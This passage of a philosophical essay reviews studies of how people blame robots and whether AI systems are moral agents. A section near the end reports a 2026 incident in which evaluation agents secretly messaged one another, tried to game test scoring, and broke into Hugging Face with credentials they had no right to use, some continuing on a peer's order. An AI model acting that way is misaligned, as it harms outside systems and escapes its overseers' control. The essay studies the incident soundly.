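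Weakening people's belief in free will doesn't seem to weaken their desire to punish, as we might expect if people inflate free will to justify punishment. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow et al., 2022) combined 145 experiments and found that arguments against free will lower people's belief in it, but found no evidence that this changes anything else. *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For* (Monroe, Brady and Malle, 2016) found that moral judgements were influenced by the choices available to the particular agent, but not by general beliefs about free will. So general belief in free will may be a poor place to look for evidence of either order. People's beliefs about a particular man's or robot's ability to choose matter more, and the deed affects those beliefs more reliably.

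### Robots that attack an old man

Nearly all the wrongdoers in those studies were people, whom readers already took to be conscious and able to choose. Blaming a machine could do more to make readers see a mind in it. Swiderska and Küster tested this in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020), with a case much like the one on the hospital ward. An elderly man stumbles, and a robot either harms him or doesn't.

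They tested two competing theories. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner's theory of *moral typecasting* holds that people sort those involved in a moral event into agents, who do things, and patients, who feel the effects. If so, agents should seem good at planning and controlling their actions, whether they do good or harm. According to theories of *dehumanisation*, by contrast, people deny human qualities to those who behave badly. Mansur Khamitov, Jeff Rotman and Jared Piazza had already found in six experiments that people credit malevolent agents with less agency than kind or neutral ones.

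In the first experiment, 125 people read about a care robot that either attacked a man or failed to support him when he tripped. Those who read about the attack rated the robot lower for agency and consciousness than the others did, but about the same for its capacity to feel. However, they didn't think the attack was intentional. On a scale from 1 (definitely accidental) to 7 (definitely intentional), the attack averaged 2.86 and the failure to help averaged 2.40. Many of them presumably thought the robot had broken down, which makes the experiment a poor test of whether malice makes a machine seem more or less like a person.

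In the second experiment, 112 people saw a picture of a robot attacking the man with a club, reaching out to catch him, or doing nothing. This time people saw the attack as fairly intentional. Ratings of agency and consciousness didn't differ significantly between the three robots. The helpful robot scored highest for the capacity to feel, at 3.39, against 2.67 for the attacker and 2.42 for the robot that did nothing. The attacker scored slightly above the neutral robot here, although Swiderska and Küster conclude that malevolent robots seemed to have less of a mind than benevolent and neutral ones. The result suggests that helping made a robot seem to feel more, not that attacking made it seem to feel less. They also note that the helpful robot's face may have looked afraid for the man, which would give people a reason to credit it with feelings.

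The third experiment is the most convincing. In its short animations, a human or a robot either kicked the man in the back or ran over and knelt beside him as he fell. The 129 viewers credited the kicker with less agency, less consciousness and less capacity to feel, whether it was a human or a robot. The deed explained about 16% of the variation in agency ratings, while being a human or a robot made no detectable difference to those ratings (4.50 against 4.35). Viewers did think the human could feel much more than the robot (5.32 against 2.91).

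People thought the kick was very wrong and very intentional, but they saw less mind in whoever did it. This seems to be the opposite of what the responsibility-first view predicts. However, the questions about agency covered understanding others and knowing right from wrong, as well as planning and self-control. Kicking a frail man is evidence that a robot doesn't understand these things, or doesn't act on them. People could lower their ratings for that reason, without any urge to dehumanise it. The third experiment also had no neutral robot, so we can't tell whether the kick lowered the ratings or the rescue raised them.

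This also helps to reconcile Swiderska and Küster with Clark. Clark finds that wrongdoers seem freer, and Swiderska and Küster find that they seem to have less of a mind, but the studies asked about different things. We can think that a man chose to hurt someone and also that he is thoughtless, impulsive and blind to other people's pain, and this is a fairly common way to despise someone. If the daughter is angry with the care robot, she may insist that it could have stopped and also call it a stupid machine.

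### Victims who gain a mind

There is better evidence that harm can lead people to see more of a mind in the victim. Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner called this the "harm-made mind" in 2013. As Swiderska and Küster report, people credited a comatose patient, and even a corpse, with more mental capacities if somebody had deliberately harmed them than if nobody had. The explanation is that people expect a wrong to involve both a mind that intends harm and a mind that suffers it, so they supply the second when it is missing. But people saw less of a mind in a fully conscious victim who had been harmed.

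This supports the idea that a moral judgement can come before an attribution of mind, and can even produce an attribution that makes no sense, as with the corpse. But people attributed these minds to victims, who are moral patients, and nobody in these studies held the patient or the corpse responsible for anything. The result would extend to agents only if people who see someone suffer also look for a mind that caused it. This is plausible, since people have blamed storms and failed harvests on witches and gods. Swiderska and Küster's experiments come closer to testing it, and in them an old man's suffering didn't make the robot that kicked him seem more conscious than the one that helped him.

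The researchers did find that viewers thought the man suffered slightly more when he was with a human than with a robot (6.09 against 5.68). They speculate that harm from a lesser mind seems less serious. If so, the daughter might find that other people take her father's broken hip a little less seriously because a machine dropped him.

### How the three views fare

On the properties-first view, changing the deed should change blame but not perceived mind. Yet people see a wrongdoer as freer than someone who does something neutral, and even Monroe and Ysidron found this. The view can still hold if their explanation is right. A deed is evidence about the agent, so people may infer from it what he wanted and that he chose it, and only then blame him. An experimenter who changes the deed would then also unintentionally change what people infer about the agent's mind. Clark's eight studies with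 equally unusual acts make it harder to explain all the results this way, but the near-zero effect when both acts are bad makes it easier.

The responsibility-first view is most successful at explaining attributions of free will, but only those made to a particular wrongdoer. It explains attributions of other mental capacities poorly. Nobody has shown that blaming an agent makes it seem more conscious. Björnsson and Shepherd's comparison counts against a direct effect of responsibility judgments on attributions of consciousness, and participants rated the robot that kicked the old man lower on every measure of mind. A defender could say that people did not need to see the robot as conscious to blame it, but that abandons the claim that blaming an agent leads people to see it as conscious.

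The single-cluster view most naturally explains why describing the humanoid as deterministic lowered its ratings for consciousness, free will and responsibility together, and why insects seem to people to feel something before they have thought about it. But the parts of the cluster don't always change together. Uncontrollable humanoids seemed freer without seeming more conscious, and the robot with the club seemed to act more deliberately than the others but wasn't rated higher in agency on the questionnaire. If people do form a general impression of an agent, they seem able to change one part of it without changing the others.

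## Do people blame machines that they think have no mind?

If people blame a thing only after crediting it with a mind, they won't blame machines they think are mindless. It is hard to tell whether they do, because "blame" has several uses. People who blame a traffic jam for making them late mean only that it caused the delay. When the daughter on the ward blames the care robot, she may mean only that it caused her father's broken hip. She may also mean that the robot did wrong and has to answer for it, or just that somebody should pay for the injury. Blame for a machine thought to be mindless is a problem for the properties-first view only if people mean that the machine is morally at fault.

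### A robot that knows about the groundwater

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people in the United States a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that "can make its own decisions". Jarvis knew about the pollution in half of the versions. The harm also varied, as many people fell ill in half of the versions because a dry season left the pollution undiluted, while in the others heavy rain diluted it and nobody fell ill.

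Participants thought the act about equally wrong whether an employee, a company or a robot did it. They blamed the company about as much as the employee, and blamed the robot somewhat less. Their average blame for a robot that knew about the pollution was still above the middle of the scale. Whether the agent knew about the pollution accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, after setting aside the other factors, compared with about 4% for the kind of agent.

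So people will blame a robot, at least when they have just read that it knows what it is doing. They also agreed that the robot knew, which is unsurprising because the story included that fact. Their answers about desire are more informative because the story didn't mention it. On average, participants denied that Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater, about as firmly for the human as for the robot. They seem to have blamed all three agents for knowingly taking a risk rather than for malice.

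Participants may have said the robot knew things only in the way people say a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes when it indicates. Stuart and Kneer consider two ways that speaking like this could lead to blame. People might blame the robot without thinking, and stop attributing mental states to it if someone pointed out that they were doing so. Or they might come to believe that the robot really has mental states. To find out which, Stuart and Kneer asked participants to rate four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it (in quotation marks), had information about it, and was aware of it. If people were speaking metaphorically, they should have preferred the more cautious wordings for the robot. They showed no such preference, and Stuart and Kneer conclude that people mean it literally.

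The test is too weak to support that conclusion. Participants rated all four statements, so they never had to choose between them. Anything that knows a fact also has information about it, so it is consistent to agree with both. Participants who thought the robot knew only figuratively could also have agreed that it knew because the story used the word "knows" without qualification. A better test would make people choose one statement, or describe only what the robot did and let them judge whether it knew. The four statements also don't mention feeling, so participants may have thought that the robot they blamed knew about the pollution but felt nothing.

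Stuart and Kneer also review earlier studies. Bertram Malle and colleagues found that about 60–70% of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents for breaking moral norms. Jaime Banks asked people directly whether a particular robot had a mind, and about 60% said no. These were different people judging different machines, so we can't conclude that anyone blamed a machine they thought had no mind. In another study, people who blamed a robot justified this by citing its thoughts, intentions and choices, just as they did for a human. The properties-first view predicts this, although people can also come up with such reasons after deciding to blame.

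### Less blame when people fall ill

People tend to blame a human more when an act turns out badly. Stuart and Kneer found the reverse for the robot, and they call this the inverse outcome effect. Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. They were also less willing to say it had known about the pollution, even though they had read that it did.

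Stuart and Kneer suggest that when people get hurt, we want to find someone who can fully answer for it, so we play down the robot's part and keep looking for a human. When nobody gets hurt, we are freer to blame the robot. If this is right, people's judgement about who *ought* to answer for the harm affects how much they think the machine knew. That is a kind of responsibility-first effect, but here wanting to blame somebody else leads people to see less of a mind in the machine. The daughter might likewise decide that the robot is a mere machine once she considers suing the manufacturer.

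The evidence for this effect is thin. Only about 45 people read each version of the robot story. The fall in blame was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not significant when it didn't (p = .078). Stuart and Kneer hadn't expected the effect, and another study in their review is evidence against it. People in that study blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and the difference was larger when the accident did more harm.

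### Robovie and the twenty dollars

*Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (2012), by Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, tested how people judge a robot they have met rather than one they have only read about. Forty students each spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. At the end, Robovie wrongly scored their scavenger hunt and told them that they hadn't won the $20 prize. According to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), 65% said in interviews that Robovie was at least partly to blame, and some accused it of lying or cheating.

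Those accusations are moral ones, since we don't accuse faulty bathroom scales of lying. The students also held Robovie more accountable than they would have held a vending machine, though less than a human. A vending machine that keeps your money also causes a loss, so the students must have meant more than that Robovie caused theirs.

But *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* reports that every student engaged with Robovie socially and that many credited it with mental, emotional and social attributes, so not all of them considered it mindless. We can't tell from these totals whether the students who blamed it were the ones who saw a mind in it. The students could also have been wrong about Robovie. *Time* pointed out that people in another room were controlling it, so there were human beings to blame for the bad score.

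*Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness* (Gary, 2014) used the same robot to study praise. In one study, 48 adults watched a video of a person working with Robovie on a creative task. Half learned that Robovie acted by itself and half that someone was controlling it remotely. People were willing to say that Robovie could be treated unfairly, for example if nobody credited it for its ideas, and more willing if they had learned that it acted by itself. But they also said that Robovie couldn't *experience* unfairness. So adults can think that an agent deserves credit while denying that it would feel anything if it didn't get any. In a larger study, people saw more agency in Robovie specifically when it seemed to produce its own speech. In another, Robovie received more credit when it seemed to act by itself, and the extra agency that people saw in it statistically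 accounted for the difference. However, this was credit for ideas, such as having one's name on an award, which a person can deserve for a clever design without deserving any moral praise.

### Robots that fail to try

We don't usually blame a student who fails an exam after working hard, but we may blame one who went out partying instead. To see whether people treat robots the same way, van der Woerdt and Haselager showed 63 adults online videos of a NAO, a small humanoid robot, failing at seven tasks (*When robots appear to have a mind*, 2019). In one task, the robot had to put a toy giraffe in a box. Some participants saw it drop the giraffe, as if it lacked the ability. Others saw it grasp the giraffe properly and then throw it away, as if it were unwilling to make the effort.

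| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Seems unable | Seems not to try |
|---|---|---|
| Has control and makes its own decisions | 2.12 | 2.80 |
| Is to blame | 1.55 | 2.04 |
| Makes the viewer angry | 2.30 | 2.48 |

People blamed the robot slightly more when it didn't seem to try, but they didn't blame either robot much. Blame was strongly correlated with how much agency they saw in the robot (r = 0.82), and the difference in blame between the two groups disappeared once van der Woerdt and Haselager controlled for perceived agency. This fits the view that people blame a robot to the extent that they think it controls what it does. But participants answered all the questions together after each video, and the researchers say they can't draw causal conclusions. The robot that threw things was also less predictable, which could explain the difference equally well.

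Unlike in studies of human failures, viewers weren't significantly angrier with the robot that didn't try, and they weren't keener to switch it off and put it away. For a Strawsonian, who thinks blaming someone means resenting them, the extra blame may not be moral blame. But it would be hard to resent a robot on a screen for mistreating a toy giraffe, and the daughter has much more reason to be angry.

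### Children and the block tower

In *Children's Psychological and Moral Attributions to a Humanoid Robot*, Lopez-Mobilia (2015) introduced 67 children aged five and seven to a NAO robot called Robbie. For half of them, Robbie appeared to move by itself. For the rest, an adult held a controller wired to Robbie and said things like "I'm making Robbie walk." Robbie then walked up to a tower of blocks, which another child had supposedly built and wanted to keep, and knocked it down with a punch. The children answered questions on a scale from 0 ("no, not at all") to 3 ("yes, a lot"). "Accountable" in the table combines three questions: whether it was Robbie's or the adult's fault, whether they had been bad, and whether they should get in trouble.

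| Average rating, from 0 to 3 | Robbie moves by itself | An adult controls Robbie |
|---|---|---|
| Robbie can think, feel and do things on purpose | 1.54 | 0.97 |
| Robbie is accountable | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| The adult is accountable | 0.35 | 1.68 |

Children thought Robbie had clearly less of a mind when an adult was controlling him, but they held him almost as accountable as when he wasn't controlled. They blamed the adult much more, so they understood what the controller meant, but most of them blamed both. This fits poorly with the properties-first view, and it also suggests that young children don't share Courtenage's opinion that being controlled is an excuse.

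Some of this may be causal blame, since Robbie's fist hit the tower. But something that is merely a cause doesn't get in trouble. With only about 33 children in each group, the study could also have missed a real difference of up to about half a point.

Seven-year-olds credited Robbie with only about half as much mind as five-year-olds did (0.84 against 1.64), yet they were more likely to say that he had been bad (1.76 against 1.15). We would expect the opposite if children judged how bad Robbie was by how much of a mind he had. One explanation is that five-year-olds were much more inclined to think that what happened was an accident.

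The best predictor of blame was the belief that Robbie could "do things on purpose". Children who believed this held him more accountable, while beliefs about his thoughts and feelings didn't reliably predict blame. In the first study, Lopez-Mobilia used this to argue that children blame a robot more when it moves by itself because they think it can act on purpose. However, the ratings of purpose in that analysis averaged answers from before and after the tower fell, and children gave the later answers after they had already judged Robbie. A second study, with 44 children, gives better evidence that the belief came before the blame. Children who said before seeing the tower fall that Robbie could do things on purpose were more likely to say afterwards that it was his fault, and this earlier belief accounted for about 16% of the variation.

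Seeing Robbie act by himself also changed what children believed about him. In the first study, they became more convinced that he could do things on purpose (from 1.18 to 1.85), but not that he could think or feel. In the second study, this happened only with five-year-olds. A robot that walks across a room and punches a tower looks purposeful whether or not anyone blames it, and, as Lopez-Mobilia recognises, children might have changed their minds just as much after watching Robbie do something harmless. The change therefore doesn't establish that blaming Robbie made him seem more capable of acting on purpose, as a responsibility-first theorist could claim.

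### Punishing a machine that isn't aware

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, come closest to finding people who blame something they think has no mind. They asked 3,315 people in the United States about harm that an AI program, a robot or a human caused in medicine or war. Participants rated how responsible the agent was, how much it should be punished and how aware it was of what it did, on a four-point scale numbered here from 0 to 3.

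| Average rating, from 0 to 3 | AI or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Should be punished | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of what it did | 0.54 | 1.92 |

In a study by Lima and colleagues, people assigned machines about 60% as much responsibility and punishment as humans, but less than 30% as much awareness. Lima and colleagues go too far when they write that people want to punish machines without recognising "any mental state" in them, because awareness was the only mental state they measured, and its average rating was low but not zero. The averages alone also don't show that anyone wanted to punish a machine they thought was completely unaware, since the people who wanted punishment might have been those who saw some awareness.

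We can check this using the standard deviations, which measure how spread out the answers were. For awareness, the average was 0.54 and the standard deviation was 0.88. If every answer was 0, 1, 2 or 3, at most about 37% of participants thought the machine was at all aware (the maximum occurs if 28% answered 1 and 9% answered 3). For punishment, the average was 1.42 and the standard deviation was 1.28, so at least 57% wanted some punishment (the minimum occurs if 30% answered 2 and 27% answered 3). Even if everyone who thought the machine was at all aware also wanted to punish it, at least 57 − 37 = 20% of participants wanted to punish a machine that they thought wasn't aware of what it had done.

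This is good evidence that a substantial minority will punish a machine they believe is unaware. They may still have thought it had some kind of mind, one that could make a decision without being aware of it, and they did want more punishment for machines that acted autonomously than for supervised ones. The respondents also answered before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and someone who has since argued with a chatbot might answer questions about awareness quite differently.

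It is also unclear what they wanted punishment to do. On average, they denied that punishing a machine would achieve retribution or deter it from doing the same again, though they thought it could learn from its mistakes. If by "punishment" they just meant retraining, the people who were most confident that machines can learn should have wanted the most punishment, but the two were uncorrelated (r = −0.02). People who thought punishment would achieve retribution or deterrence did want more of it. Most people also opposed letting machines own anything, so they couldn't consistently have hoped for compensation from the machine.

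Wanting to punish something isn't the same as morally blaming it, and researchers have often confused the two. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, point out that one well-known study of self-driving cars measured blame partly by asking whether the car should be destroyed after an accident. But people can want a dangerous car destroyed without thinking it did anything wrong.

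Ungless and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a computer program split money unfairly. Participants gave up part of their own reward to reduce the program's share, although they later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. They may have been acting on an impulse that they didn't endorse on reflection, or treating the program as they would have treated a person who cheated them. Either way, their behaviour is weak evidence of whether they thought the program was morally responsible.

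Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which the law punishes a developer, or nobody, and the victims of an AI system still feel that nothing has been put right. They cite Christina Mulligan's argument that people can't simply choose to be satisfied by punishing someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. Lima and colleagues suggest testing whether people are less keen to punish a machine once its manufacturer has been punished. We could also ask the daughter how she felt about the robot after the manufacturer had paid for her father's care and engineers had fixed the fault. If she no longer wanted anything done to it, she had probably wanted compensation and an end to the danger. If she still thought the robot owed her father an apology, it would be much harder to deny that she was morally blaming it, and we could then ask her whether she thought it had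 a mind.

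## Deciding whether an artificial agent is a moral agent

The care robot doesn't owe the father an apology just because his daughter may feel that it does. If the hospital had to decide, it could use one of three tests, which we can call the mind test, the capacity test and the treatment test. Under the mind test, it would first find out whether the robot is conscious and has free will, and consider blame only if it has both. Under the capacity test, it would check whether the robot grasps moral reasons and can act on them, without considering what it feels. Under the treatment test, it would set aside what the robot is and consider how people should treat it, mainly whether holding it responsible would be fair and would do any good.

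### The mind test

To use the mind test, the hospital would need a theory of consciousness that covers machines, and researchers haven't agreed on one. It would also have to choose an account of free will. If freedom requires being able to do otherwise with every physical fact held fixed, ordinary software would probably fail, because a program returned to a saved state and given the same random numbers does the same thing again, apart from small differences caused by the hardware. If freedom is responsiveness to reasons, the hospital would have to find out how the robot handles reasons, which the capacity test already checks. The mind test therefore mainly adds a requirement of consciousness.

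Gudmunsen argues that our ignorance about other minds shows that moral agency doesn't require consciousness at all. He calls this argument the epistemic challenge:

1. Humans don't know whether other agents are conscious.
2. If they don't know this, their judgements about who is a moral agent can't depend on who is conscious.
3. If those judgements don't depend on consciousness, moral agency doesn't require it.
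4. So moral agency doesn't require consciousness.

Critics reject the first step because we seem to know that other people are conscious. Other people behave as we do and have brains like ours, and the theory that only one of us feels anything would be much stranger. Gudmunsen accepts this. Critics of the third step say that a requirement can hold even if nobody can check it. Leonard Dung, writing about moral status, points out that water would still be H2O if we couldn't test most samples of it. Gudmunsen answers with an imaginary planet where half of the watery stuff is H2O, half is another compound, and nobody can tell them apart. People there call all of it "water", and he thinks it makes more sense to say that their word covers both compounds than that they are wrong half the time.

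He then narrows the argument to non-humans. We may know that other people are conscious, but we don't know this about many animals or about machines. Our judgements about non-human agents therefore can't depend on whether they are conscious, and moral agency can't require consciousness of them. Marc Champagne objects that viewers of *Star Trek* take it for granted that the alien Worf deserves praise and blame. Gudmunsen replies that Worf is played by a human actor in facial prosthetics, and that viewers are much less sure whether the programme's sentient gas deserves praise or blame.

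The imaginary planet, where nobody could identify H2O in any sample, gives less support to the narrower argument. If people could test the water in their own lakes but not on a distant moon, their word would probably still mean H2O, and they wouldn't know whether the moon had any. Similarly, a concept that people formed among conscious human beings could require consciousness and leave us unsure about machines. Gudmunsen thinks this is unfairly human-centred, because humans and non-humans should start as equal candidates. He compares it to keeping Newton's physics because we know more about the objects it describes well. But Newton's physics makes wrong predictions about particles, whereas the consciousness requirement only leaves us unsure about robots. People's judgements can also depend on what they *believe* about consciousness, without any knowledge of it. Shepherd's participants judged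 Sal very differently depending on what they had read about his mind.

The challenge works better against the mind test than against the requirement. A hospital can't wait to find out whether a robot is conscious when nobody knows how to establish that, and there may be no fact to find. Gudmunsen cites David Papineau and Peter Carruthers, who argue that "conscious" could refer equally well to a way of processing information or to the brain activity that carries it out in humans. A machine that processed information in that way but had no neurons would then be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. This argument depends on disputed assumptions about how consciousness relates to the brain, but if it is right, more research on the robot wouldn't settle whether it is conscious.

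### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched thousands of agents, each a separate run of a model with its own task, to measure how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave one another messages and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes dangerous actions that no human directed. It adds that the agents were trying to get around a check that its version of the test didn't include, so the break-in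 didn't improve their scores.

The mind test gives no answer in this case. Some agents wrote excited messages when they found the others, but models learn from human writing and could produce such phrases whether or not they felt anything. METR investigated what the agents did and why, not whether they had experiences.

The capacity test can draw on much more evidence, because these models write out their reasoning before they act. Someone who adopts Semler's four capacities would look for signs that the agents noticed what was morally relevant, counted it as a reason and acted on it, and understood why it mattered. Below, words like "reasoned" and "refused" describe what an agent wrote and then did, and leave open how much it understood.

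The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face do seem to have noticed that they were hacking, although Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI didn't know. METR later found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and that some questioned whether it was ethical. It saw no case in which an agent concluded that breaking into Hugging Face was an intended part of the test.

Far fewer agents acted on these doubts. One declined to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. OpenAI quotes an agent that called the break-in "clearly unethical" and refused to join. But 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them joined in. One of them accepted that the attack was out of bounds but then wrote, "task impossible,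 peers doing it. We should continue."

This is a bad excuse, but it doesn't count against moral agency. People who know something is wrong and do it anyway are the most typical targets of blame. An agent that noticed a problem and carried on would look more like a moral agent than one that never noticed it.

It is harder to tell whether the agents' remarks about ethics influenced what they did. In one exchange, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, worried that this might be improper, and asked the others to consent or object. Another agent objected that it would be "social engineering", which means manipulating people to get into a system, so the first agent dropped the idea. In another exchange, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first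 took this as authorisation and continued. If an order from a peer is as effective as a good reason, the agents may have been responding to the latest message rather than to moral reasons.

Their sense of proportion was also strange. Judging by its name on the message board, the agent that objected to the email seems to have earlier given the others working Hugging Face credentials. It may have recognised "social engineering" as a forbidden category without grasping that breaking into the company was worse. Yet agents also applied moral ideas to one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and one reluctant agent wrote that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead. Members of a criminal gang can show the same loyalty, but METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

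The evidence has gaps. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI systems, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. The investigators scanned only 10 to 30 of these to find out whether the agents knew they were out of bounds. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produces its behaviour.

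A better experiment would keep the instructions fixed and change only the moral facts, such as whether a system's owner had agreed to the attack or whether the system held hospital records. If the agents behaved the same way in every version, their remarks about ethics would seem to have no influence on their actions. OpenAI ran a related test after the incident and found that agents could become more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This shows that the setting strongly affected their behaviour, but they could have been obeying instructions without caring about anybody's interests.

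The agents seem to have had some of the capacities that moral agency requires, though unevenly, while PERI, the robot with the globe, had none. But without an experiment like this, we can't be very confident that the agents understood the wrong well enough to be held accountable for it.

### Are these agents autonomous?

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argued that current AI systems lack agency, which is more basic than moral understanding. On their account, even a bacterium is an agent, because it keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive. AI systems only pursue objectives that their designers have fixed, and language models react to prompts without learning from experience as they go. AI systems are even further from full autonomy, which requires an agent to set its own goals,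 choose from an adequate range of options and question its own values.

The claims about basic agency no longer fit the most capable systems. The agents in the July tests learned from one another's failed experiments, invented rules for sharing the message board and started projects that no human had assigned. Nothing suggests that their underlying models changed during the tests, but the agents adapted over several days through what they read and wrote. The point about fixed objectives was already weak, because natural selection gave the bacterium its objective and Formosa and colleagues don't treat that as a reason to deny it agency.

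Formosa and colleagues' case against full autonomy holds up better. Most agents were still trying to get a passing score, though some sacrificed their own chances to help others. Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people who grow up under oppression and absorb values imposed by others. The comparison partly fits, since OpenAI found that training had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating. They also use Joseph Raz's example of a man in a pit whose only choice is whether to drink a drop of water now or later. An agent with an impossible task was in a slightly similar position, but it could have stopped and reported that it had failed. Several agents asked whether the attack was right, but there is no evidence that any revised its basic values. Many adults rarely revise theirs either, and we still blame them, so a lack of full autonomy might reduce an agent's responsibility without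 removing it.

### The treatment test

Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers should stop arguing about which conditions a moral agent must meet, because this gives little guidance to people who have to deal with machines. They propose asking how, and how far, we should include artificial entities in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible. They draw on Johansson's suggestion that if something shows the outward signs from which we usually infer the relevant capacities, we should treat it as if it had them. They also argue, as a precaution, that it's better to include some things that aren't moral agents than to exclude some that are.

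One advantage of this approach is that it allows partial answers. The hospital might ask the care robot to explain itself, and take the explanation seriously, without punishing it. But whether blame is fair still depends on what the robot could understand and control, as it did on Wallace's account, and whether blame does any good depends on whether the robot can change in response. Someone using the treatment test therefore needs most of the evidence that the capacity test requires, but does not have to decide whether the robot is a moral agent.

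In the July case, criticism might have done some good while the agents were running, since at least one of them gave up a plan when another objected. By the time OpenAI's security staff understood what had happened, many of the runs had ended. Most of the activity came from a single internal model, and its developers could start a new run and criticize it. The new run would have the same dispositions, but it would have no information about the break-in unless somebody supplied it. Some runs of this model may have joined the attack while others refused, so it isn't clear whether any blame would belong to the model or to each separate run.

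OpenAI quarantined the model and is training later ones to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions. This is Strawson's objective attitude, and it is hard to see what resentment would have added. It would also be unfair to blame the agents fully. OpenAI says that 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were ones none of its models had ever solved, and that its training had rewarded the same kind of behaviour. A person whose employer had treated them this way would have a partial excuse.

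### What remains the developer's responsibility

OpenAI is responsible for a good deal under any of these tests. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident in early July didn't realise what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI also ran these tests without two of its safeguards. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI also says that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

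If the agents were only tools, OpenAI lost control of dangerous tools after several warnings. If they were moral agents, OpenAI set large numbers of them to work on hacking with little supervision, and a manager can share the blame for a crime that her staff planned themselves. No human directed the attack, which shows that OpenAI didn't intend it, but not that OpenAI took enough care.

This makes the July case a poor example of a responsibility gap. Behdadi and Munthe discuss Andreas Matthias's argument that nobody can be responsible for what a learning machine does if nobody can predict it. Probably no one at OpenAI predicted an attack on Hugging Face, but people there had seen agents communicate and escape their restrictions before. A case that came without any warning could leave a real gap. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest filling it by having a person agree to answer for what the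 machine does. Behdadi and Munthe point out that this seems to leave the gap open when nobody agrees, and raise the possibility that a state or regulator could assign the responsibility instead.

### The cost of each mistake

If we treat a system as a moral agent when it isn't one, the people who built it can avoid responsibility by blaming it. If we refuse to treat it as a moral agent when it is one, we may retrain or delete something that would have listened to an explanation, and we may never ask it why it acted as it did. We would also fail to credit agents that refused to do wrong. Behdadi and Munthe assume in their precautionary argument that wrongly excluding a system is the worse mistake, but whether it is worse depends on what the system would be included in.

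Let *p* be the probability that a system is a moral agent, *E* the cost of wrongly excluding it from a practice, and *I* the cost of wrongly including it. Including it has the lower expected cost when *p* × *E* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *I*, which means when

*p* > *I* / (*I* + *E*).

The following numbers are invented. Asking a system to justify its behaviour does little harm even if it understands nothing, so let *I* be 1 and *E* be 4. We should then ask whenever *p* is above 0.2. Letting a company defend itself by saying that its system made the decision could leave victims with nothing, so let *I* be 19 and *E* be 1. We should then accept the defence only if *p* is above 0.95, and even if the system were a moral agent, that wouldn't necessarily excuse the company. If there were a 30% chance that the care robot was a moral agent, the hospital should ask it to justify its behaviour, but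 the manufacturer should not be able to defend itself by blaming the robot.

The public's wish to punish machines makes it more tempting to wrongly treat them as moral agents. A company could delete a model to satisfy angry customers while changing nothing about how it trains or supervises the next one. However, a developer that is certain its models are only tools may ignore evidence about which reasons they respond to. OpenAI and METR learned a lot from the agents' reasoning without deciding whether they were moral agents, so developers can avoid much of this problem by investigating a system as if its reasons might matter.

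### Agents that owe duties and are owed none

A future robot that passes the capacity test but isn't conscious might owe duties to its patients even though nobody owed any to it. Floridi and Sanders called the idea of moral agents that are not moral patients "utterly unrealistic", because they thought such an agent would have to act on the world while nothing in the world could affect it. Formosa and colleagues think that a machine without consciousness might be such an agent, even if people can damage it. They suggest that a robot can be a patient only if it can consciously register that something has set back its interests. It wouldn't have to feel pain or pleasure to do so, and they mention an imaginary "Vulcan" who feels neither but is still aware when his interests are frustrated.

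If this is right, we could blame the robot for dropping the old man but couldn't wrong it by kicking it. A robot that understood fairness might ask why it had duties but no rights. We could answer that rights protect interests and that it has none of the relevant kind, but this answer could be wrong. Slaveholders also had explanations for denying rights to the people they enslaved, and those explanations were false because those people were conscious. Consciousness therefore matters even to someone who has rejected the mind test, because a mistake about it could mean mistreating a being that can suffer. A developer could hold a system to moral standards without knowing whether it feels anything, but shouldn't assume that it owes the system nothing.

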